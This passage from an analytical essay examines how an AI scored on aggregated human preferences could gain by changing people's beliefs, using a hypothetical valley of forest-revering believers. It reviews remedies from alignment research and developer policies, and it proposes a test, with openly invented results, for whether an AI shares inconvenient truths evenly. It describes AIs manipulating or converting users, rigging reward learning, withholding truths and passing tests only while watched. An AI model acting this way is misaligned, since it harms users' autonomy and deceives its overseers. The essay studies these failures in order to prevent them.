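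In the valley, the result depends on what happens if the AI does nothing. If the forest would stand, the AI can't clear it, because believers would object. If loggers would cut it down, the AI can't save it, because unbelievers prefer farmland. This is true even if all 100 people currently believe, as long as one of them could lose the belief. A clinic on empty land might satisfy everyone, but one reachable state in which a person hated clinics would block it, even if nobody was ever in that state. A more persuasive AI can reach more states, so it would be allowed to do less.

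Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is very conservative. They suggest that if only inaction passes, the designers should perhaps reconsider building the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend it in realistic settings. Its alternative caps how far an AI may move people from a baseline. It also models beliefs separately from preferences, and separates the AI's choices from the interface design so that designers can tell which of the two caused a change.

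A cap limits the damage but leaves the AI a reason to use all of its allowance. Suppose the valley has 29 believers, just enough for the AI to preserve the forest, and the cap allows one conversion. The AI's score rises from 432 to 440 whether it makes one more person believe and preserves the forest, or makes one person stop believing and clears it.

### When the AI is still learning what people want

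The remedies so far assume that designers can write down whose beliefs count before the AI starts work. Many systems instead keep learning their objective from people while they act on it, which gives them another way to influence the outcome. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

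Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if an agent's actions can shift the objective it expects to learn. An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate a process that isn't riggable. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal might be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals assigned to the two sides, so that its goal will be a black win if it plays white and a white win if it plays black. The two goals are still equally likely, so the process isn't riggable, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

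They therefore define a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, the probability of objective *R* after a history *h* of actions and observations must be

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*), summed over the possible worlds *μ*.

The agent's experience can tell it which world it is in, and the world settles the objective.

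A designer can give any learning process this property by basing it on a hypothetical question. Suppose an AI is told to serve the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write in the envelope first and choose its own goal. If its instructions instead refer to the goal the person would have written had the AI never been turned on, it gains nothing by doing this, because its own message isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

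Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a parent on either side. They compared an ordinary learner with one that used the hypothetical question of what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them and took the money. Its expected score was 4.9, because it counted itself as still undecided, but its score by the correct goal was −0.1. When the ordinary learner couldn't predict the parents' answers, it asked the father because he was closer. Its expected score was then 5.2, but by the correct goal it got 2.45, while the other learner got 5.0.

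An AI in the valley could behave like the ordinary learner by questioning only people who would give convenient answers, or by never asking about the ancestors. To prevent this, designers could tell it to serve the values the inhabitants would have reported in next year's survey if nobody had switched it on. It would then have no reason to avoid questions or change the answers.

The drawback is that the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as an inhabitant. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the villagers could correct the AI whenever they thought it had misunderstood them, it could gain from influencing their corrections, but without that ability they would have to live with any mistake in the original instructions.

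Farquhar and colleagues show that this proposal and several others, including the frozen model of a user's opinions, are versions of the same method. Each calculates the AI's score as if the AI could not influence some vulnerable part of the world. They differ in which part they choose and in how they assume it would have behaved.

### People who want their neighbors to believe

Scoring by original beliefs stops an AI from changing a person to get a better rating from that same person, but not from changing one person to please another. Many people care what others believe, so for them a neighbor's faith is part of the world they are rating. The AI can therefore still get better ratings from them, even when scored by their original beliefs, by changing the neighbor's beliefs through conversation.

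Suppose the valley's 60 believers would score preserving the forest at 10 if everyone shared their faith, but only at 6 while 40 of their neighbors don't. Preserving it then yields 60 × 6 + 40 × 2 = 440 points a period. If the AI converts the 40 unbelievers and they don't object, preserving the forest yields 60 × 10 + 40 × 2 = 680 points a period by everyone's original values. Over six periods or more, the usual two-period campaign gives a higher total than no campaign.

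The unbelievers may well object to being converted, and their original values count too. But the AI adds up the scores, so over a long enough horizon it converts them unless they rate life as converts in the preserved forest below −4 on average. A gain of 4 points each for 60 people would outweigh the objections of 40 people who each rate that life at −3.

Unbelievers may instead wish that nobody believed. Suppose the believers are content with the forest and rate it at 10, while the 40 unbelievers think the faith holds the valley back and would raise their rating of the preserved forest from 2 to 8 if nobody believed. The AI would gain from ending the faith only if the believers' original selves rated a future with the forest intact but no faith above 6. Most devout people wouldn't rate it that high. If they did, the AI would end the faith and keep preserving the forest for the ancestors,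 even though nobody believed in them any more.

One remedy is to leave preferences about what other people believe out of the sum of utilities. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that the sum should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. That would exclude a wish to humiliate believers by breaking their faith, but not a missionary's wish to save her neighbors out of love.

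In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader distinction between personal preferences, about what people enjoy or have themselves, and external preferences, about what others should have. If a city is choosing between a swimming pool and a theater, and some people who never swim favor the pool because they admire athletes, counting their preference gives swimmers extra weight. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. In the valley, counting the believers' wish for a shared faith gives them a say over their neighbors' beliefs in addition to the say they have over their own lives.

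Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that such preferences can make freedom conflict with the Pareto principle. Its example is about two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it works equally well with religious belief. Suppose the AI can offer one person in the valley a course that casts doubt on the ancestors.

- Dalia, a believer, would prefer that nobody take it. If somebody must, she would rather it were she than Emil, because she trusts her own faith and thinks that he would use the course to mock the ancestors.
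- Emil, an unbeliever, would most like Dalia to take it, because he thinks it would do her good. Failing that, he would like to take it himself.

If Dalia and Emil each decide about their own education, Emil would choose to take the course rather than have nobody take it, and Dalia would choose to have nobody take it rather than take it herself. Yet both would prefer that Dalia take it rather than Emil. Whichever outcome the AI picks, it overrides either a person's choice about their own mind or a preference they share. An AI that put unanimity first could end up teaching Dalia to doubt her faith, even though she would refuse the course if the choice were hers.

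If the AI ignores what each of them wants for the other, Emil takes the course, Dalia doesn't, and the conflict disappears. Sen instead doubted that the Pareto principle should always hold, and suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people respecting one another's personal choices. An AI could gain from making people respect those choices. If it persuaded Dalia and Emil to stop caring about each other's beliefs, they would be easier to serve together, but each would have lost a conviction.

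Leaving these preferences out disadvantages anyone whose religion tells them to spread it. A Christian or Muslim who wants her neighbor to be saved may see this as concern for the neighbor's welfare, not a demand for agreement. If she is right about salvation, it matters more to the neighbor than any road or clinic. An AI that discards her wish therefore isn't neutral between her view of the world and an unbeliever's. It could count her wish to preach, which is a personal preference, and help her find a hall, but this would still leave out her wish for her neighbors to be saved.

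The line is also hard to draw in ordinary religious life. Some Jewish prayers require a quorum of ten, so a member of a small congregation has a stake in whether nine other people keep their faith. A mother may regard raising her children in her religion as part of practicing it. Dworkin's full distinction would also exclude her hopes for a dead son's soul, because they concern what someone else receives. If the exclusion covered only preferences about other people's beliefs, those hopes would still count.

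Counting such preferences at a small weight only delays the incentive. If the AI counted a tenth of the 4 points that each believer would gain from a shared faith, conversion would raise its score from 440 to 464 a period, and the campaign would produce a net gain from 39 periods onward. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the incentive because it calculates the score as if everyone's beliefs will develop without the AI's influence. It therefore also gives the AI no credit for anything it does to fulfil the missionary's hopes.

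### Side effects that remain

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good objective for it and easy for deliberate action to harm it. They give people's political beliefs as an example. Removing the AI's incentive to control something delicate protects that thing only if it is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at other goals are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many sources and can think for themselves. Religious beliefs may be stable for the same reason, but less so if everyone in a village consults one AI.

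They tested their method in a simulated recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random, and they changed faster with an accurate recommender because it kept showing people the same topics. The simulation assumes that preferences drift, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is for real users.

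Side effects needn't be harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers much of AI's present influence on people benign or even beneficial. The table compares what each remedy blocks, its drawbacks and which changes of belief it still allows.

| Remedy | What it blocks | Main cost | Changes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | Converting people to get better ratings from them | Ignores later changes of mind | Side effects, and changes that alter behavior or please neighbors |
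| Beliefs under a fixed no-action baseline | The same | Needs an unobservable baseline and ignores what people really came to believe | The same |
| Farquhar and colleagues' method | Using beliefs as a means to any part of the score | Needs a forecast of beliefs and takes past accidents as given | Side effects |
| No change from the baseline | All net influence, including side effects | Often permits only inaction | None, though the AI may work to cancel its own effects |
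| Short horizon | Changes that pay off later | No long-term planning | Side effects and quick persuasion |
| One privileged standpoint | Converting people to get better ratings from them | Someone must choose it, and it can override everyone | Side effects, and changes that the chosen standpoint favors |
| Every reachable standpoint | Policies that any possible self considers worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction | Changes within policies that every possible self accepts |
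| Uninfluenceable learning | Steering what the AI learns about its objective | People can't easily correct it later | Side effects, and changes that the learned objective favors |
| Ignoring wishes about others' beliefs | Converting some people to please others | Discards part of what missionary religions value | Everything else, unless combined with another remedy |

The literacy AI's reading lessons weaken children's belief in spirits, but nobody's beliefs enter its score, so choosing whose beliefs to score by would change nothing. A ban on changing beliefs would stop this, but only by closing the school or making the AI restore that belief after every lesson.

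## Which changes of belief an AI may still bring about

A ban on changing beliefs would stop an AI from doing much of what people want from it. A pupil who asks why there are seashells in the rocks above the valley hopes to gain a new belief. A believer who asks when scribes first wrote down a sacred text also wants the answer, though the truth may trouble her and weaken her faith, even if the AI gains nothing by telling her. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people for the better may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

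An AI's silence can also affect what people believe, even though it counts as no influence when measured against the no-action baseline. Villagers who rely on an AI may ask nobody else, and so keep a belief they would have dropped after an afternoon in a library.

A rule could instead forbid an AI from trying to change beliefs but allow changes that follow from honest answers. OpenAI took this approach in its first Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors. An AI can follow this rule and still explain the seashells. The rule works less well when a man is about to take twice the safe dose of a medicine because he believes it is harmless, since somebody should try to change his mind. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from 2025, OpenAI used the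 heading "Seek the truth together" and told models to avoid steering users with an agenda. That leaves room for some steering toward the truth, and people disagree about whether religious beliefs should be exempt.

### Indoctrination and lock-in

In the comments on *The religion problem in AI alignment*, Miller asks whether researchers who want to align AI with human values mean the values people have now, including religious ones, or the values people ought to have. If they mean the second, he argues, they are building a technology for mass moral improvement, which could equally be called political indoctrination. A powerful few would choose the values and promote them to other people for those people's own good. Miller expects developers to find this tempting. Religious organizations might too, since AI could help them recruit members, identify heretics and undermine rival faiths. Miller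 fears an arms race among these organizations.

Miller argues that a developer who promises alignment with human values, and then replaces the values of most of humanity, hasn't delivered what they promised. But he doesn't defend every value people hold. When another reader suggested a long period of reflection on which values are right, he agreed that it might be advisable.

Wei Dai has the opposite worry. An AI that took religious people exactly as they are might shield them from anything that could weaken their faith, because they value it. False beliefs could then become permanent and do great harm. Wei Dai recalls that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told him few people would want their AI to do this. But some parents might want it for their children.

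Wei Dai's tentative remedy is for AI to encourage good reasoning, which might eventually lead people to give up false religious beliefs. He calls this "metaphilosophical paternalism" and distinguishes it from indoctrination, which promotes particular values, such as a view about income redistribution. He says somebody must first work out what good reasoning is, including in philosophy and morality. He thinks this is unlikely to happen before AI reaches human level, and expects that in practice institutions will use AI for indoctrination.

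Miller replies that religious people may define good reasoning differently. They might put faith above reason, revelation above observation and tradition above open-mindedness. Suppose the AI in the valley never mentions the ancestors but teaches everyone to believe only what they can check. A villager who thinks the elders' testimony settles questions about the ancestors would see this as an attack on her religion. Her objection would be reasonable, because anyone who accepts the AI's rule can no longer treat that testimony as enough.

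An AI could also abuse Wei Dai's distinction. If unbelief raised its score, it could promote whichever habits of thought tend to produce unbelief and present them as good reasoning. His condition would guard against this, as long as people settled the standard without regard to the AI's score. A more modest approach is for the AI to help people apply standards they already accept. Believers question witnesses and compare accounts when they judge a neighbor's story or a rival religion, and an AI could help a believer examine her own tradition the same way if she asked. Some people would lose their faith as a result, but Miller's objection would have less force against this approach.

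### How the change comes about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI and philosophy, judges a change of values by how it came about rather than where it leads. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Her position covers both Miller's fear and Wei Dai's.

In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps offering. Daniel chose the process and could have stopped or redirected it at any time, while the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Ammann finds Finley's case unclear. Nobody forced Finley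 to watch, but the algorithm served a company's commercial interests and may have made it hard to stop. Long-term use of a chatbot probably resembles Finley's case more than the other two.

Judging changes this way rules out some that would do good. Ammann accepts that it would generally forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

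Her test fits values better than beliefs. Daniel can stop going to concerts, but someone who learns that a sacred text is younger than her priest told her can't decide to unlearn it. So with beliefs, people need control earlier, when they choose whether to ask, whether to hear the other side and when to end the conversation. The campaign in the valley fails this test even if everything the AI tells people is true, because nobody asked for it.

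A record of someone's opinions doesn't show which kind of change took place. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift over time. An AI should probably give their later answers more weight if they are working out what they think, but it should treat the shift as noise if they are answering erratically. Designers need to know what caused the shift to choose between these treatments.

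*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses treating every change as a discovery about what the person wanted all along. That might work for someone who had always had a taste for jazz without knowing it, but not for someone who adopts a new way of life in order to become a different person, since she had no such preference to discover.

Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in how people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a settled theory of how to help someone who is changing. But teachers aren't usually paid more each time a pupil gives up a belief, whereas an AI may have an incentive to change people's beliefs so that their values are easier to combine.

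### What replaces a lost belief

A believer who freely investigates and concludes that there are no spirits still has to work out what to care about next. Abram Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* extends the ghost example to someone whose morality centers on pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. They are her reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives. Demski describes three ways she might react to learning that ghosts don't exist:

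- She drops the explanation but keeps her values, so she still thinks that lying is wrong.
- She drops every value that she had explained by ghosts and keeps what is left, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- She keeps some of those values and drops others, perhaps by asking which she would have held anyway and which the belief had warped.

She might not trust her first reaction, whichever it was. An AI that predicted that reaction perfectly and acted on it would then serve her badly, because she would want to think the matter through. Demski suggests that she needs philosophical help to do so. A reader objected that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so she would go on protecting her family as before. That may be true of many believers, but it is least true of the kind Demski has in mind.

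Her reaction also affects the AI's score. The valley example assumed that anyone who stopped believing would rate the options as unbelievers do, which is close to the second reaction. Suppose instead that the 60 former believers still love the forest as the place where their families have always gathered, and score preserving it at 9 and clearing it at −5. The best total is then 620 a period, compared with 680 while they believed. Ending the belief would lower the AI's score unless the AI also influenced what people valued afterward. It could do that without a campaign, since a woman who has just lost her faith might ask it what she should live for now, and it could recommend whatever it can most easily provide.

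Demski separately warns against an AI that responds to a problem it can't find in its own model of the world by convincing people that the problem is solved. He would rather have it use models that people trust to track what they care about, much as a patient may trust an expert's judgment of her depression over her own. A believer might trust a priest about the dead in this way, but she has no obvious reason to trust an AI about them, however much it knows about soil or roads.

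### Contented converts

Suppose an AI gradually persuades the grieving mother that her son has no soul, and a year later she is calm and says she is glad. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this kind of later approval justifies the influence in a similar case, where an assistant soothed Alice's worries about her health instead of helping her eat well. Alice now endorses what happened, but she might have found the idea horrifying beforehand.

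Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) argues that satisfying people's wants is a poor measure of justice if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when it forms in this way, without the person noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He distinguishes adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Buddhist might, and from learning through experience. The fox would probably want the grapes again if they came within reach, but someone who had tried grapes and disliked them would not.

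The mother's case is stranger than the fox's because she believed she could still act on her hope, by praying for her son's salvation. She gave up that hope because her AI assistant could do nothing to bring his salvation about. The change also did not begin in her own mind as a way of sparing her pain, so it is closer to manipulation, which Elster keeps separate from adaptation.

Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. For example, a runner who ruins her knee might come to love swimming. Her preference is adaptive, but it would be absurd to tell her that she doesn't really like to swim. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

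The mother may well pass this test, but the AI may have shaped how she reflects as well as what she believes. Elsa would no doubt pass too, by endorsing her love of jazz. A harder version would be to first tell the mother how the change came about, including that the AI's score rose when she stopped believing. If she still endorsed her new outlook, that would be better evidence that it was her own.

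Even then, she might have a complaint about the conversion, just as a man whom a recruiter tricked into emigrating can love his new country and still hold the lie against the recruiter. Bruckner's test is about whether her present preferences are worth acting on, so it bears on how the AI should treat her now. Converting her back would be a second intrusion, so the AI should probably serve the outlook she has, while its designers count the conversion as a failure and stop rewarding it.

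It is also unclear whether the conversion made anything better. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg distinguish two views of why it is good to give people what they want. On the *satisfaction view*, the value lies in the preference being satisfied, while on the *object view* it lies in whatever the person prefers, such as a standing forest or a son's salvation. If the AI replaces the mother's wish for her son's salvation with a wish for a warmer house, and then provides the house, the satisfaction view counts this as an improvement. On the object view, her original wish made her son's salvation valuable, and replacing that wish did nothing to save him.

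An AI scored on people's current ratings in effect follows the satisfaction view, whatever its designers think. Defenders of that view could limit the damage by counting the mother's old wish as unsatisfied even after she drops it, much as many people feel bound by promises to the dead. Once she has changed, defenders of the object view must decide whether to value what she used to want or what she wants now, so they again face the choice between original and current beliefs.

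### What developers tell their models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bans its models from changing people's beliefs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) restricts how its model Claude may do so. Even if an operator (a business that builds on Claude) tells it to, Claude should by default not deceive users in ways that could do them real harm or that they would mind, or psychologically manipulate them against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. On contested political topics such as abortion, it should by default keep its own opinions to itself, though it may discuss the arguments. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of homogenizing people's views. A passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives Claude's influence on society as one reason honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person.

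The phrase "against their own interests" leaves a loophole, because an AI that thought the mother would be happier without her belief could conclude that persuading her to drop it was in her interest. The ban on harmful deception would still apply, but a sustained effort to persuade her using only true statements might not violate it.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026, is built around five values, one of which is human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Ammann's self-determination, and it would count against an AI that wore the villagers down. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to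 the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. A believer asking whether her ancestors can hear her would be a hard case.

Few of these rules are firm constraints. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists Anthropic's firmest rules, called hard constraints. They cover dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and illegitimate seizures of power, and none concerns changing what people believe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises not to use its own system messages, the background instructions a model receives, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

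| Rule | Status | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's hard constraints | Absolute, but none is about beliefs | Often a single conversation |
| Claude shouldn't manipulate users against their interests | Default that operators can't switch off | A conversation, or an operator's instructions |
| Claude should keep its opinions on contested politics to itself | Default | A single conversation |
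| Claude should be wary of homogenizing views | Aim | A comparison of many users over time |
| OpenAI's models should support human agency | Aim, with some defaults | Mostly effects on users over time |
| OpenAI won't use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity | Company promise | OpenAI's own instructions to the model |

A developer can enforce its rules on businesses by cutting off their access, but to make a model follow its rules, the developer has to rely mainly on training, which is imperfect. Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* says the company uses its constitution at various stages of training. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

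Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but thinks clear rules make more sense when errors would be very harmful or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Changing beliefs on a large scale arguably calls for such rules, because an AI that scores higher when people agree is a poor judge of whether they should agree. Both companies' documents mainly describe how a model should behave, not how developers should score it in training, so a company could write excellent rules and still train its model on ratings that reward persuasion.

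### Sharing inconvenient truths

These arguments suggest a criterion that developers could test, though it is an inference and not an established standard. An AI with no incentive to make people easier to serve together would share truths that make their values harder to combine as readily as truths that make them easier to combine. In symbols,

P(share | relevance, evidence, gain) = P(share | relevance, evidence),

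where the gain is how much the AI's score would change if people came to believe the truth in question. How relevant a truth is and how well the evidence supports it may affect whether the AI shares it, but the gain may not.

The criterion leaves open what people should end up believing, so Miller and Wei Dai could perhaps both accept it. An AI would fail it by telling believers only what weakened their faith, or by hiding anything that might disturb them. The criterion also gives sensible results for several earlier examples. The literacy AI passes if it would teach reading just as much in a place where reading strengthened belief in spirits. Alice's assistant fails if it avoids mentioning the dangers of fast food because she is easier to please when she doesn't know them. Even an AI scored by people's original beliefs can fail. For example, if the villagers' faith keeps them from cutting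 firewood in the forest, the AI gains by hiding evidence that might make them doubt.

Researchers could measure this in a simulated valley. They would give the AI one of two versions of a forest survey, equally relevant and well supported. In one, the oldest trees are 400 years old, as the elders have always said, and in the other they are only 80. Simulated villagers would ask about the forest's history, and the researchers would count how often the AI mentioned the trees' age with each version.

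They would train one copy of the AI in a valley with 60 believers and another in a valley with 28. Under the earlier scores, an AI that changes one person's belief at a time gains 8 points for each new believer in the first valley and 20 points for each believer lost in the second. A survey that supports the tradition therefore helps the AI in the first valley and hurts it in the second. The table shows invented results for three kinds of AI.

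| Kind of AI | Age of trees in the survey | Mentions it with 60 believers | Mentions it with 28 believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the incentive | 400 years | 70% | 50% |
| Follows the incentive | 80 years | 50% | 70% |
| Has a secular slant | 400 years | 50% | 50% |
| Has a secular slant | 80 years | 70% | 70% |
| Treats both alike | 400 years | 60% | 60% |
| Treats both alike | 80 years | 60% | 60% |

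The first two kinds of AI behave identically in the valley with 28 believers. Only their behavior in the other valley shows that one is responding to its score and the other has a slant from another source, perhaps its training data. With each percentage based on 200 conversations, a gap of 20 points would be about four times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance.

An AI could pass this test by never telling anyone anything, so researchers would also have to require it to be helpful. It could also mention both ages equally often but present one as a remarkable discovery and the other as an item in a list, so they would have to measure how far the villagers' beliefs moved. A model that recognized the test might treat both results alike only during the test. Researchers could also mistake tact for a response to the score, since an AI that avoids telling a grieving mother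 something painful may be sparing her feelings or protecting its rating. To help tell these apart, they could have people judge in advance how painful each truth is, then compare truths that are equally painful.

The criterion also covers only truths that somebody can establish, such as the age of a tree. It doesn't cover whether ancestors live in the tree, so an AI could press its own view on that question without violating the criterion. Some believers would disagree about which truths can be established. If a villager counts what the elders see in dreams as knowledge, she will think an AI that never passes it on is withholding the truth, and Miller's objection applies again.

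Sharing truths evenly can still make people more alike. If the trees are only 80 years old, an honest AI will say so to anyone who asks, and some believers may give up their faith. The villagers may then be easier to serve together, and the AI may score higher. The criterion allows this as long as the AI would have been just as ready to tell them the trees were 400 years old if that had been true.
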